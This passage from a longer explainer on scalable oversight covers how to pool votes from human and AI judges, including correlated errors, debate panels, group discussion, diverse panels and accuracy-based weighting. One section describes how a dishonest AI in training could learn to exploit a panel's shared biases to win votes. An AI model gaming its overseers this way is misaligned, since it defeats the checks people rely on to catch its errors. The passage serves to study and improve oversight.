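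An employer can estimate r by giving several overseers the same seeded errors. If each overseer misses 40% of the errors, and their misses are independent, two overseers will both miss 16%. If two overseers both miss 23% instead, r is about 0.3, because (0.23 − 0.16) / (0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 0.29. Hiring people who agree with the company's own researchers, as some AI developers have done, probably raises this correlation.

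The effective number measures how much noise remains in the average vote. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how much difficulty varies between questions. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model, gives each question its own chance of being judged correctly. Under this model, if five judges are each right 60% of the time and r is 0.3, their majority vote is right about 63% of the time, compared with 68% if their errors were independent.

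Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that the judges are right. If those five judges were independent, they would all agree in 9% of cases and be right in 88% of those. With an r of 0.3, they would all agree in 33% of cases but be right in 73% of those.

On one benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations between AI judges' errors of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of copies of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries built from MiniMax models. Seven Qwen3 judges would therefore count as barely more than one independent judge, and seven MiniMax judges as about 1.4. Estimates of the juries' accuracy were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points with Condorcet's formula, and by less than 1 with the beta-binomial model. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent.

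Another comparison of AI judges, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), tested juries that take the middle score of three or four models. No jury was significantly better than the best single judge on any dataset. One judge, Jev, was confident but wrong on 83 items that all the other judges had also scored. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Some of those items may have been mislabeled, since several models agreed on a different answer from the label.

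People probably differ from each other more than copies of one model do, but they may still make the same mistakes because they read the same fluent answer and may check it with the same web searches. Recchia and colleagues found that searching the web can make people more confident in a wrong answer. Five people who ran the same searches might wrongly be counted as five independent checks.

According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asking enough people can remove random noise from human judgments but not systematic error. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible causes of systematic error, and treats reducing it as an open problem.

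### Votes on AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested voting on the debates about unfamiliar science described earlier. After the experiments, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members never met as a group, so the researchers calculated how each group would have voted, both with equal votes and with votes weighted by each person's confidence. In half of the groups, most members began with a true general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist. In the other half, most began with a false one.

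| Groups and method | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, equal votes | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| All groups, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Mostly true beliefs, equal votes | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Mostly false beliefs, equal votes | 19.4% | 41.7% |

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% in weighted votes came from the debate, which improved equal votes by the same 19.4 points. Weighting added 2.8 points, or two groups out of 72. It could hardly have added much, because in a group of three, a lone dissenter wins a weighted vote only by being more confident than the other two combined.

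The benefit of voting is also modest. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of three independent judges with that final accuracy would be right 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed. With only 72 groups, the observed figure could easily be off by 10 points, so the match is weak evidence that people's errors were independent. The gain from debate looks larger for groups than for individuals partly because the groups' accuracy started lower.

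The weakness of voting is clearer in the last two rows of the table, where groups whose members mostly began with a false belief were still wrong more often than not after the debate. If an AI's falsehood fits a common misconception, most randomly chosen panels will have a majority who already believe it.

### Should judges discuss before voting?

In a discussion, someone who has noticed an error can tell the others, but someone who is confidently wrong can also persuade them. In another experiment by Carro and colleagues, 127 people judged a debate and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes in small online groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterward. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

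Discussion with AI judges was not clearly better. Each of 105 people talked with two AI judges, one assigned to each side, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

The researchers studied judges in the minority only in all-AI panels. They instructed each judge to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while varied panels included five models and judges with different assigned demographic identities. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion.

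| AI panel | Minority judges who were right | Minority judges who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, varied | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, varied | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges who were right gave in to the majority more often than judges who were wrong. The pattern reversed in varied panels, but the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges. In seven-judge panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were varied and lowered it slightly when they were uniform.

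Requiring agreement did the most harm. When three uniform judges had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 25% when they could disagree. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

It is unclear whether human panels would behave the same way. The AI judges were instructed to hold their beliefs, and a model that knows the truth may be quick to drop a false belief once another judge gives it a reason. The varied panels also differed in both model and identity, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped.

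Discussion may work better on other tasks, such as estimating numbers. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, in which one-minute discussions in small groups improved collective accuracy. People can move part of the way towards a better estimate, but when they choose between two answers, they can only keep their answer or switch.

It is probably safest for panel members to vote privately first, then discuss only the questions they disagree on. Voting first keeps their errors as independent as possible and gives the employer a record of anyone who later abandons a right answer. The discussion could then focus on evidence that everyone can check, such as a line of code or a passage in a source. No experiment here tested this combination, and it would not help when everyone makes the same mistake, because there would be no disagreement to discuss.

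### Which differences between judges help?

The case for diverse panels is strongest when an AI can learn what its judges get wrong, because adding judges with the same bias would not make that bias harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, which argues on theoretical grounds that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

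A panel of varied judges is harder for an AI to win over than a panel of similar ones, but not impossible. Suppose one judge is easily impressed by statistics, another by famous names and a third by a friendly tone. An AI that relies on statistics alone would win over only the first judge and lose the vote, but it would win every time against three judges who were all impressed by statistics. An AI in training might learn to combine statistics with famous names, which would win over two of the varied judges and carry the vote. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments argued for assigned statements, so the experiments did not test whether a panel can withstand an AI that searches for the panel's weak points.

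Diversity is useful only if it makes judges' errors less alike without making the judges much less accurate. In the earlier example, a panel of five judges who were each right 60% of the time, with a correlation (r) of 0.3, was right 63% of the time. Five fully independent judges would reach 63% if each were right only about 57% of the time. Removing all of the correlation therefore helps only as much as making each judge about 3 points more accurate, so an employer should not give up much accuracy to get a more diverse panel.

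By this standard, differences in knowledge are probably the most useful. A pharmacist and a statistician will notice different errors in a report on a drug trial. But a simple vote can waste this knowledge, because four members who don't know the correct dose can outvote the one who does. A panel of specialists should therefore let any member delay an answer by pointing to a specific error.

Differences in belief also seem useful on disputed subjects. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, skeptics judged about as accurately as people with mainstream views, so a mixed panel would lose little accuracy. Members with opposite views might be less likely to accept the same falsehood, though nobody in that study voted as a panel.

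There is less reason to seek variety in thinking style. People who enjoy effortful thought resist an AI's persuasion slightly more than others, so adding people who dislike such thought might only weaken the panel. Variety in trust can also do harm. If two of five overseers approve almost everything and two reject almost everything, their votes usually cancel out and the fifth decides alone.

### Whose vote should count for more?

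Weighting votes by confidence is easy, because judges only have to say how sure they are. It helps if confident people are more often right, as they were after the debates. It is riskier after consultancy, which raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

Judges can even be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. Carro and colleagues found that when AI judges were instructed to hold a true belief, a randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time. When the judges were instructed to hold a false belief, this fell to 10% to 37%, so giving more weight to confident judges would strengthen the error.

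Past accuracy is a better basis if the employer can measure it. When judges choose between two answers and make independent errors, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. A majority vote with equal weights is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. The formula gives the best judge a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, so the best judge always decides and the panel is right 90% of the time. At least six judges with 60% accuracy would have to agree to outvote the best judge.

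An overseer's approvals and rejections can deserve different weights. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by H/F, as explained earlier, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F). Overseer A's approval multiplies the odds by 1.5, and A's rejection divides them by 4. Overseer B is more cautious, approving 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so B's approval doubles the odds and B's rejection divides them by 1.75. When the two disagree, the odds that the answer is correct fall by half if A rejects it but by only about 14% if B does, although a vote with equal weights would count both cases as ties.

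The reliability of these weights depends on the overseers' past scores, which are noisy when the tests are short. A perfect score would also give an overseer infinite weight. An employer should therefore pull extreme scores towards the average and update the scores as overseers judge more seeded errors.

A judge's record on one kind of answer may also poorly predict its record on another. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes an AI jury that uses features of each text to predict which judges will be reliable on it. When the jury checked whether texts were supported by their sources, it still became less reliable as the texts grew longer and more complex. Weighting can favor the judges that do better on a particular kind of text, but it can't help much when all of them do poorly.
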